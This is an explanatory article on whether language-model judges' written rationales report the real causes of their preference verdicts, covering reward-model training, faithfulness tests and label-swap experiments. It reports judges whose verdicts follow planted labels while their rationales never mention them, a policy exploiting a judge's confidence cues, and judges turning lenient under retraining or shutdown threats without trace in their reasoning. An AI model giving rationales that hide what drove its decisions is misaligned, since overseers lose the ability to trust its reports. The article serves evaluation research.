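# Testing whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for a preference judgement

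## Preference judgements, rationales and what "faithful" means

A preference judgement is a decision that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect large numbers of these judgements to rank language models and to train new ones. At first people made the judgements, but language models now make many of them. A model used this way is called a judge, and its decision is called the verdict. Many judges also write reasons for the verdict, which are called the rationale.

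People read a rationale to judge whether a verdict was reached for good reasons. This only works if the rationale describes what actually produced the verdict, but a language model can write a sensible rationale for a verdict it reached in a different way.

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Answer A correctly says "About eight minutes and twenty seconds". Answer B takes three paragraphs to give the same figure, explain the distance involved, and add in the same assured tone that light from the Moon takes about twelve seconds to arrive, when it actually takes a little over one. A judge sees A first and B second, picks B, and writes that it did so "because it is more accurate". The stated reason is false, since B contains an error and A does not. Whether the judge nevertheless picked B for that reason is a separate and harder question.

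### How preference labels train a model

A preference label, the record of a preference judgement, holds little more than the prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Some annotators also score how much better the winner is, but Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most often discard this score and keep only which response won.

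From many such labels developers train a reward model, which returns a number for a response. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.0. The gap r(A) − r(B) is −0.8, so the probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31, and the probability that B wins is 0.69. Adding ten to both scores would not change these probabilities. Training lowers a loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. If the label is B, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the label is A, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the model is larger.

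This calculation ignores the reasons for a preference. A label for B raises B's score relative to A's whether the person or model chose it for its accuracy, its length or its position on the screen, and the reward model learns whatever features of the text go along with winning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including that a single number determines the preference and that individual annotators have no effect on it, and adds that these often fail in practice. Answer B could lead a labeller to make two ordinary mistakes described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026): taking a longer response for a more helpful one, and rewarding confidence in a false answer.

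The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drift from a frozen copy of the original policy. They measure the drift as a KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text. The policy therefore maximises roughly the average of r − β × KL, where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward is only a proxy, and Lambert warns that a policy can over-optimise it.

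If B won because it was longer, training on many labels like this one will make the policy write longer answers. A developer who had read only the explanation that B was "more accurate" would wrongly expect the policy to become more accurate.

### Which judges write reasons, and when

The kind of reward model just described is called a scalar reward model. Its builders replace the part of a language model that outputs text with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. The resulting model produces no text and so no rationale, which means any reasons for its scores have to come from another source.

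A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, which instructs the judge to compare two answers, give a short explanation, and only then output A, B or a tie. The judge is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. These instructions show the judge which reasons would look bad in a rationale, but they are not evidence that length no longer affects its choice.

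A generative reward model also writes a rationale and then a verdict, but developers have trained it for the job. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company combined generative reward models, calibrated to human judgements, with other checks to train for properties such as helpfulness that a program cannot easily verify. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) shows how the training can work. The model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a long chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in text) and ends with a choice. It receives +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 otherwise, and nobody grades the reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same scheme with rewards of 1 and 0, and reports inconsistency between such models' verdicts and their reasoning.

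Training on the verdict alone favours text that helps the model reach the right label, which is some reason to expect the text to affect the verdict. But it doesn't directly reward the model for reporting its reasons accurately. *Reward Reasoning Model* nonetheless describes generative reward models in general as providing "interpretable and faithful feedback".

The same paper has evidence on how much the written reasoning contributes. Its team trained a second judge on the same data and base model to give the verdict directly, with no reasoning. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, the larger reasoning judge scored 91.2 overall and its direct-verdict counterpart scored 90.4. The reasoning judge did better on reasoning problems, by 98.3 to 90.9, but the direct judge did better on ordinary chat, by 96.1 to 94.7, and on harder chat, by 85.1 to 81.1. For chat comparisons,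 a judge can therefore reach verdicts at least as good without writing any reasons. These scores are averages over two separately trained models, so they don't show whether the reasoning drove any particular verdict of the judge that wrote it.

Researchers disagree about whether the writing makes for a better reward model. Lambert places generative reward models somewhat behind the others on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) compares one of each kind, trained on the same labels from the same small Llama model, and finds the generative one clearly ahead at ranking responses. But it brought only marginal gains when its verdict probabilities served as scores in reinforcement learning. This is partly because those probabilities often collapse to near-certainty after explicit reasoning, which makes them poorly calibrated as scores. One would see a near-certain verdict after a chain of thought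 whether the reasoning had decided the matter or the verdict had been settled before the first word.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what precedes it, so it matters whether a judge writes its verdict or its reason first. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) used an output format with two fields, the selected response and then a concise reason. A judge that fills them in that order writes a post-hoc rationale, which cannot have caused the verdict but may still describe the cause correctly.

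*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a prompt with the opposite order, in which the judge gives its reasoning first and names the better response last. The rationale can then influence the verdict, but it need not. The prompt has the judge begin by justifying why one response outperforms the other, which presupposes that the judge already favours one. Some judges write a long chain of thought before the verdict and a short reason for the user after it, and these two texts need separate tests.

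### What could have made the judge pick B

Length is the most obvious possible reason for the judgement. B is many times longer than A, and Lambert names length bias among the known difficulties of training on preferences.

Position is another. B came second, and some judges favour one slot over the other regardless of what stands in it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to have the judge compare every pair in both orders and average the scores. (The judges there write thinking traces too, but only the scores go on to train the policy.)

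The judge may also have responded to B's confident tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and human judges did not. Reflection AI had a related problem in training. Its judge at first graded factual answers on five levels, with confident correct answers above hedged correct ones, and the policy learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The company then switched to three outcomes: correct, abstained and wrong. This case shows that tone can affect a reward, although the judge compared single answers with a reference answer and made no preference judgements.

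The last candidate reason is that the judge may have accepted the mistaken twelve-second figure for moonlight and credited B with one more correct statement than A. Tapwal and colleagues list overlooking misinformation among the documented weaknesses of judges.

The explanation "because it is more accurate" is false if the model chose B for its length, position or tone, but true if the model chose B because it misread a fact, even though the judgement is then a bad one. The four causes can also act together, as when the supposed extra fact makes the comparison close and B's length then decides it.

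### Three properties of a rationale

A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what produced the verdict. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing as a reason for the verdict. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. A rationale is *correct* if what it states is true and is a good reason for preferring the response that won. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explicitly distinguishes correctness from faithfulness, stating that a sound argument for the right answer to a task is independent of how the model reached its answer.

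The first three cases below show that each property can hold without the other two. In all three, the reader does not know how long moonlight takes to reach Earth.

| Verdict and rationale | What produced the verdict | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, "it is more accurate" | B's length | no | yes | no |
| B, "it is longer" | B's length | yes | no | no |
| A, "B is wrong about moonlight" | A's place in the order | no | no (the reader believes B) | yes |
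| B, "it is more accurate" | the judge believed the false figure | yes | yes | no |

The first and last rows contain the same words and the same verdict, so readers cannot tell them apart by studying the rationale.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers across explainable language processing kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, even though the word "faithful" was not new (they trace it to 1985). One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its output will tend to sound like what people say, but nothing in the training ties it to what the other model did. They concluded that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

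They also ruled out usefulness as a test of faithfulness, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, if a judge wrote fluent reasons for good verdicts and clumsy ones for bad verdicts, the reasons would help readers tell which verdicts to trust, even if all the reasons were invented.

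In 2023 Turpin and colleagues studied the problem in language models that write out a chain of thought. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, the models often relied on hidden cues to reach their answers but omitted those cues from the written reasoning, even though the same model gave both the answer and the explanation. Later researchers have added similar cues to the material shown to judges, such as a label naming a response's author.

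The reverse error is to treat every feature a rationale mentions as a cause of the judgement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examines judges that compared answers with and without citations. Some judges mentioned the citations and then declared a tie, which the paper counts as noticing a cue without using it.

Measures of rationale quality often concern correctness. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a rating form that gives a rationale one point for naming a specific, substantive difference between the answers, and none for merely stating that one is more accurate. The method covers only rationales for correct verdicts, so it would exclude the judge's remark about B, which would otherwise score zero. The rater sees the question, both answers and the rationale, so a high score means that the judge gave a good reason, but the judge may have decided on other grounds.

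Some authors use "faithful" in a stricter sense. Tapwal and colleagues first define it by an equation under which adding the rationale must not change the probability of the verdict, given the evidence in the texts. This is hard to apply because a rationale usually names the winner, so reading it makes the verdict all but certain. The equation then fails even for a true report, unless the evidence alone already fixes the verdict, in which case it holds for any text. Tapwal and colleagues call a direct check intractable and test something narrower, whether the verdict and rationale stay stable when irrelevant labels change. But they treat length as a property of the text, not as a label, so a judge that always picked the longer answer and always praised its accuracy could pass. *The Judge Who Never Admits* likewise expects a perfectly faithful judge to keep its verdicts stable when labels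 swap places. That is a sensible demand on a judge, but it differs from requiring the rationale to be true of the verdict the judge gave.

Nobody can read a model's reasoning directly and compare a rationale with it, so faithfulness tests are proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this because an explanation in words only approximates a very complicated process, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For example, a judge's rationales might be dependable when one answer contains a plain arithmetic slip, but close to worthless when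 two good essays differ mainly in length.

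## Deciding whose reasons the explanation must report

A judge may write "B is better because it is more accurate" about its own verdict. A model may also write it about a label that a person gave, or about a pair of answers that a scalar reward model scored. The sentence explains a different decision-maker's choice in each case, so testing whether it is faithful requires different evidence.

### A judge, a reward model and a person

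When a judge explains its own verdict, the true reasons are facts about the computation that turned the prompt and the two answers into that verdict. Researchers can investigate this computation directly by rerunning the judge with answer B shortened, the order of the answers reversed, or a misleading label attached. They can also alter the judge's written reasoning partway through or examine its internal states.

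These facts stay the same if somebody else writes the explanation. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Such judges often output only a category, so a separate model proposed the reasons. An algorithm then picked out the words that most affected the judge's decision, and another model discarded any reason that those words did not support. In one example, a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, and the explanation cited cutting off heads. The check ties the reason to words that affected the decision, but only loosely, because "cut off" would support "violence" as well as "use of a knife".

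A scalar reward model is a fixed function from text to a number, so the true reasons for its scores are facts about that function. Explanations of these scores are relatively easy to test because researchers can edit a response and score it again as often as they like.

When the label comes from a person, however, a model can only guess at the reasons for it. Suppose a labeller skimmed both answers about sunlight and picked B because it looked more thorough. A developer then gives a language model the prompt, the two answers and the label, and asks why B is better. The model can only look for differences that might lead somebody to choose B. Its reply, "it is more accurate", reads like a report but is a hypothesis about the labeller's reasons. The same is true of reference rationales that a model writes from a known label.

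The tests for judges cannot show whether this hypothesis is true. Rerunning the explaining model with a shorter B would show how that model arrives at its explanations, but not what the labeller would have chosen. The evidence has to come from the labeller, either from further choices or from their own explanations, which are often unreliable.

### Inferring reasons from a set of labels

If a labeller cares about accuracy, knowing this should help to predict labels that the explaining model has not seen. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues applied this idea to whole datasets in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). They show a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask it for principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. They group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each principle to each pair and picks one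 response or neither. The researchers drop principles that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs or that do not help to recover the labels. They call the remaining short list a constitution. To test it, they have a language model use it to label pairs that were not used to write it.

They tried this on AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 response pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o already agreed strongly with the majority labels, and a constitution did not raise its agreement. High accuracy on these labels is weak evidence for the constitution, since the model would have recovered most of them anyway, so they also reversed every label. With 65 pairs for writing the constitution and 65 for testing it, agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% without the constitution to 66% with it. With 324 pairs for each step, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

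The constitutions clearly contained information about the labels. But the researchers had made the reversed labels by flipping the majority's choices, and no annotator had followed the principles to arrive at them. The principles therefore described a pattern in those labels without giving the reasons that had produced them.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method with six sets of models on three datasets. It recovered 64.5% of held-out labels on average, where guessing would recover 50%, and a version that rewrites weak principles reached 65.5%. Some of this accuracy came from the model applying the list. When the team replaced that model's overall judgement with a majority vote among the original principles, accuracy fell to 60.7%, and the two ways of applying the same principles agreed on only 73.4% of pairs.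 A list that favours both brevity and detail leaves whoever applies it to decide which principle matters more when choosing between A and B. Clifford and colleagues also found that constitutions with quite different content could recover the labels equally well.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the responses instead of asking a model for reasons. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few features, learns 32 features for a dataset, of which about four are active in a given pair. A language model describes each feature in words after seeing five pairs in which that feature is strong. A regression then estimates how strongly each feature is associated with a response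 being preferred, controlling for length.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the same task scored 0.766. Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing, which the method had not used. Another language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features, and 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active in that pair. With four inactive features picked at random, 33.3% matched at least one. The features therefore have some connection to what people say about their choices, but the high rate for random features makes many of the matches weak evidence of it.

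This method would be a poor way to test whether B was chosen because it was "more accurate". The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

### Why good prediction does not identify the reason

Suppose that in every pair a labeller saw, the longer answer also contained more facts. Let d_L be B's advantage in length and d_F its advantage in facts, and give each a weight in the Bradley-Terry model:

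P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_L × d_L + w_F × d_F))

If the two advantages are always equal, only the sum w_L + w_F affects the probability. A labeller who cares only about length (weights 1 and 0) will produce the same pattern of labels as one who cares only about facts (0 and 1), or one who likes length and dislikes facts (3 and −2). More such pairs will never distinguish these labellers. A padded answer, with d_L = 1 and d_F = 0, would distinguish them, because it would win with probability 0.73 for the first, 0.50 for the second and 0.95 for the third.

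In practice such features usually favour different answers in some pairs, but perhaps not in many. Suppose length and facts favour the same answer in 90% of pairs, and the labeller picks the longer answer 80% of the time whatever the facts. The true account, "picks the longer answer", then predicts 80% of the labels, while the false account, "picks the answer with more facts", predicts 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Both figures are higher than the average Clifford and colleagues report. The gap between them comes entirely from the 10% of pairs where length and facts favour different answers, which is six or seven pairs in a test set of 65.

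*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in learned reward functions. A reward function can predict held-out preferences almost perfectly by using variables that only correlate with the true causes, and then give poor results once a policy optimises it.

People usually infer the reasons for a choice from background knowledge. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. Language models can make similar guesses, which is why their explanations of other people's choices sound sensible. But these guesses are based on what people usually care about, so they would miss a labeller who picked whatever came first.

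Movva and colleagues found a feature that predicts annotators' preferences well but is probably not the reason for them. In one dataset, responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after allowing for length. The annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant answers, because when the researchers read the examples, sustainability appeared to have nothing to do with the prompts. A dislike of environmental advice seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The correlation still matters to developers, because a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

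A pattern across a dataset can also be wrong about the person who gave a particular label. In the same dataset, annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The explanation "It uses a list" would be a good guess for an unknown annotator, even though it would be wrong for those 18%.

With reward models, researchers can check both whether an explanation predicts the model's preferences and whether changing the behaviour it cites changes the model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain reward models' preferences. In its best setting, the explanations predicted those preferences with 91.56% accuracy. Only 48.44% of the stated reasons passed a stricter test, in which adding the cited behaviour to the losing response had to raise that response's score and removing it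 from the winning response had to lower the winner's score. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, but the gap between the two results is large.

Asking people can provide more evidence about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each. They showed people the preferences that a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct these. The corrections improved predictions of later choices. This suggests that people's statements carry information that their choices don't, although the statements could still be wrong about particular choices. A more direct test would show labellers new pairs in which length varies and the facts stay the same.

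### How strong a claim to test

Even when it is clear whose reasons are at issue, "because it is more accurate" may mean just that apparent accuracy had some effect on the choice, or that accuracy was the main reason. Many readers will also assume that the rationale leaves out no important cause. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses this kind of assumption to learn from people. For example, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape may be implying that they do not care about its weight.

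Suppose the judge in the running example favours B by 0.8 on the scale used in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that B wins with probability 0.69. Suppose also that this margin is the sum of four contributions:

| Feature of B | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Greater length | +1.0 |
| The false moonlight figure, which the judge takes for an extra correct fact | +0.3 |
| Assured tone | +0.2 |
| Second place in the order | −0.7 |

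Deleting the false figure reduces the margin to 0.5 and B's probability to 0.62, though it also shortens B slightly, which a real test would have to allow for. Apparent accuracy therefore had some effect, and the rationale passes the weakest test. But cutting B to A's length while keeping its claims and tone changes the margin to −0.2 and makes the judge pick A, so length was the main reason, which the rationale omits.

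A rationale can also name the main reason and still be seriously incomplete. If the false figure had contributed 1.0, length 0.9, tone nothing and position −1.1, the margin would again be 0.8. The false figure would now be the largest cause in B's favour, but without B's extra length the judge would have picked A.

Editing a response can change its score without changing which response the model prefers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model compares two responses to a request for advice about school exams. Making the preferred response vaguer, and so less helpful, lowered its score but left it ahead. The preference reversed when the response was edited to encourage cheating, which made it less harmless. This does not show that harmlessness was the main reason for the original preference,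 because encouraging cheating may just be a larger change than being vague.

In practice, the contributions of different features may not simply add up, which makes "the main reason" harder to define. A judge might pick B if it is longer or if it seems to contain more facts. If B has both advantages, removing one would leave the verdict unchanged, but removing both would reverse it. An evaluator who edits one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

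The claim that an explanation leaves out nothing important is the hardest to support, because nobody can list every feature that might have mattered. A single influential omission refutes the claim, but failing to find one supports it only for the features tested.

| Whose choice the model explains | The stated reason had some effect | It was the main reason | No important cause is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
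| The judge's own verdict | Edit the stated feature, run the judge again and look for a change in the probability of its verdict | Compare that change with the effects of editing length, tone and order | Add a cue or edit an unmentioned feature, and check whether the verdict changes without acknowledgement |
| A person's label | Show the labeller pairs that differ in the stated feature; predicting held-out labels shows only a correlation | Use pairs in which the rival features favour different responses | Look for unmentioned features that improve prediction, then vary them in new pairs |
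| A scalar reward model's score | Add or remove the stated feature and score the response again | Compare the score changes from edits to rival features, including edits to several at once | Edit features that the explanation omits and look for large score changes |

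## Planting an irrelevant cue and reading what the judge says about it

A rationale can leave out a cause that nobody thought to look for. To get around this, an evaluator can add a cue to the prompt that should not affect which response is better, check whether the cue changes the verdict, and then read the rationale to see whether the judge mentions it. The evaluator doesn't have to list every influence on the judge, because the test concerns only the added cue.

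### How a label swap works

The usual cue is a label that makes a claim about where a response came from. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a judge favours experts. For answers A and B about sunlight, and for every other pair in the test set, the steps are:

1. Fix the two texts and the order in which the judge sees them.
2. Add a sentence about each answer, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field" and "Response 2 was generated by an unknown source". Run the judge and save its verdict and rationale.
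3. Swap the labels, so that B now has the expert author. Change nothing else, and run the judge again.
4. Compare the two verdicts.
5. Search both rationales for references to the labels.

Each pair then has one of four outcomes:

| Verdict with the expert label on A | Verdict with the expert label on B | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | The swap made no difference |
| B | B | The swap made no difference |
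| A | B | The verdict followed the expert label |
| B | A | The verdict went against the expert label |

The answers stay in the same positions in both runs so that any preference for the first slot affects both equally. Position bias can still hide a label's effect, because a judge that always picks the first answer will do so regardless of the label.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) name two measures. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the evaluator swaps the labels. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that explicitly cite the cue as a reason for the verdict. They regard a high shift rate with a low acknowledgement rate as the sign of unfaithful reasoning.

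### What the label swaps found

Marioriyad and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains Reddit users' answers to factual questions, and LitBench contains pairs of short stories, each pair written to the same prompt. Some labels gave the source as an expert, a human, a language model or unknown, and others dated the text to 1950 or 2025.

On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. With the dates swapped, it picked the same answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini shifted by 16 points. Changing a label from "unknown" to "expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. On the stories, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model by 16 points, and Gemini did so by 22. Marioriyad and colleagues found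 that no rationale mentioned a label in any condition, and that the judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The same three researchers and two others extended the test in *The Judge Who Never Admits* to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The shifts that the two papers report for GPT-4o with date labels are identical, so the second paper is best read as an extension of the first and not as an independent replication. These are its results for two kinds of label on the stories:

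| Judge (LitBench stories) | Shift toward "2025" (points) | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift toward "educated" (points) | Rationales mentioning education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

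The date label determined most of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, but none of the model's rationales mentioned the label.

Results on the factual questions were more mixed. Four judges never mentioned the dates, although GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and Llama by 37. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%, but they still shifted by 37 and 32 points. They also mentioned education in 58% and 76% of their rationales on these questions. When the same two models judged stories, they mostly stopped mentioning the labels, though the labels still affected their verdicts. A judge's acknowledgement rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

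Gender labels had very little effect. The shifts ran from −6 to +4 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 100 pairs, and no judge mentioned the labels.

Some of these labels are arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown author, so a judge that cannot check every claim might reasonably give such information some weight. This is a fair defence of the verdict, at least on factual questions, but a complete rationale would still mention any label the judge relied on, even for a good reason.

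### Counting the changed verdicts

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of judgements that change when the labels are swapped. Its tables instead report how often the judge picks the first response under one arrangement of labels minus how often it does so under the other. Some of the values are negative, which a proportion cannot be. *The Silent Judge* has the same mismatch between its definition and its tables.

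Let T be the number of pairs in which the verdict follows a given label, W the number in which it goes against that label, and n the number of pairs. The two quantities are:

share of verdicts changed = (T + W) / n

difference in selection rates = (T − W) / n

Suppose that in 100 pairs the verdict follows the "2025" label 35 times and goes against it 5 times. The share of changed verdicts is 40%, but the difference in selection rates is 30 points. If the verdict followed the label 20 times and went against it 20 times, the share would still be 40%, but the difference would be zero.

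The published figures are therefore minimums for the number of changed verdicts, and the true number can sometimes be much higher. GPT-4o's selection rates of 72% and 42% could result from 30 changed verdicts, all toward the newer label, or from as many as 86, with 58 toward it and 28 against. The ambiguity matters less for Claude 3 Haiku, because a difference of 71 points in 100 pairs means that at least 71 verdicts changed.

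The difference shows whether the judge favours a label overall, and random changes tend to cancel out. The share of changed verdicts also detects the effect of a label that helps some responses and hurts others, but it includes verdicts that would have changed if the evaluator had rerun the judge on the same input. Readers can calculate both measures if the evaluator publishes the number of pairs with each of the four outcomes.

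### Counting the right rationales

The acknowledgement rate also doesn't show how often a model acknowledged a label that changed its verdict, even when read alongside the percentage of verdicts that changed, because the researchers calculate it over all pairs, including those where the label changed nothing. For Gemma's results for dates on ELI5, suppose for simplicity that 37 verdicts changed in 100 pairs and that 46 pairs had a rationale mentioning the date. All 46 mentions could belong to the 63 pairs whose verdicts stayed the same, which would mean Gemma acknowledged none of the changes. Or 37 of them could belong to the changed pairs, which would mean it acknowledged every one.

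Very low acknowledgement rates avoid this problem, because if no rationale mentions the date, then no rationale for a changed verdict does either. Even Qwen's 13% for education on the stories is informative. The paper averages this rate over both arrangements of the labels, so 13% means 26 of 200 rationales. The verdict changed for at least 74 pairs, and each pair has two rationales, which makes at least 148. At most 26 of these, or 18%, can have mentioned education.

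For higher rates, the evaluator needs to count mentions among the changed pairs only. It also helps to run the judge once without labels, because the two rationales for a changed pair are not equally at fault. Suppose that without labels a judge favours A by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and that an expert label adds 0.5 to whichever answer carries it:

| Labels | Margin in favour of A | Verdict | Did the label change the verdict? |
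| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 | A | – |
| Expert on A | 0.7 | A | No |
| Expert on B | −0.3 | B | Yes |

A judge may prefer A when neither response is labelled but choose B when B has the label. If it explains that choice only by accuracy, it omits the thing that made B win. The same explanation when A has the label omits only something that strengthened the preference, since A would have won anyway. Swapping the label shows that the verdict depends on it, but not which explanation has the worse omission. Neither of the label-swap papers reports results for unlabelled prompts, which would show this, although the prompt template allows for them.

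### Whether the judge writes its reasons before or after the verdict

The prompt in both papers uses the verdict-first format described earlier, in which the judge names the selected response, gives "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and adds no other commentary. The tests therefore measure what judges leave out of post-hoc rationales, although both papers describe their results as evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning. Judges might mention the cue more often in a chain of thought written before the verdict.

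The prompt's wording also encourages the judge to leave out the date. The judge is told to consider correctness and clarity, and then asked why the response is *better*. A date does not make a story better, so the judge could answer properly by just describing the response. Asking "What led you to choose this response?" would be closer to what the researchers wanted to know, though these results don't show how much the change of wording would matter.

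In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints at the answer in questions for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to Marioriyad and colleagues' summary, the models often followed the hints and rarely acknowledged them. Tapwal and colleagues, describing the same study, add that the models rarely acknowledged a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. These models were solving problems rather than comparing responses, so the result only suggests what a judge might do.

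### A cue about the consequences of the verdict

In *Context Over Content*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges acknowledged a planted cue in their reasoning before the verdict. Each judge scored one response at a time and labelled it safe or unsafe, so it made no preference judgements. The cue was a short passage in the instructions about what would happen to the model that had written the response. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another they would be shut down permanently, and in a third, models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

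The researchers ran three judges on the same 1,520 responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, with and without these passages. On the two safety benchmarks in the set, the threat of retraining lowered the share of responses labelled unsafe by an average of 3.0 percentage points. The largest effects were usually on borderline responses. In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues give a peak fall of 9.8 points in a sentence about retraining and shutdown, but this figure comes from the passage about deployment to millions of users. With the retraining passage, the share of the same responses that the same judge labelled unsafe fell by 7.1 points, from 33.1% to 26.0%.

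Something other than the threat itself may have made the judges lenient. The passages about shutdown and deployment had average effects of −2.6 and −3.0 points, almost the same as the retraining passage. The researchers, who had expected the prospect of wide deployment to make judges stricter, suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any added passage headed "important context" changes the verdicts a little. The experiment cannot rule this out because the baseline prompt contained no neutral passage of similar length.

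One of the judges, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes a chain of thought before giving its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched these chains of thought for words related to the cue and report no matches in 4,560 judgements, though their detailed results for this judge cover only 3,460. They conclude that reading the chain of thought cannot detect the bias.

The complete absence of matches is a little suspicious, because the search terms included common words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A model reasoning about thousands of responses, many of them about dangerous chemicals or other harms, would probably use at least one of these words even if it ignored the passage. The judge may have ignored the passage in its reasoning, but the search may also have failed. A good check would be to plant a few known mentions in the text and see whether the search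 finds them.

It is also unclear how this leniency would affect a preference judgement. The verdict would change only if the passage helped one response more than the other, which is possible because the effect was larger for borderline responses.

### What silence proves

Suppose a verdict reliably changes when two labels swap places, and neither rationale mentions the labels. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the labels made the difference to at least one verdict, and the rationale for that verdict omits an important cause. This refutes the strongest claim in the previous section, that no important cause is missing.

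The judge's stated reason may still be true when a planted label changes the verdict. In the example with the margins, the judge might write that it chose B for its detail, and that detail might really have added to B's score. The label changed the verdict only in combination with everything else that favoured B. An evaluator would have to edit the detail to find out whether it had any effect.

The label may also have affected the verdict through the stated reason. A teacher who hears that a professor wrote an essay may read it more charitably and sincerely find it clearer. Similarly, the expert label could make a judge more likely to treat a doubtful claim as correct. The explanation "It is more accurate" would then describe a real step towards the verdict but leave out what caused that step. A developer would still want to know about the label, since the same answer would have seemed less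 accurate without it.

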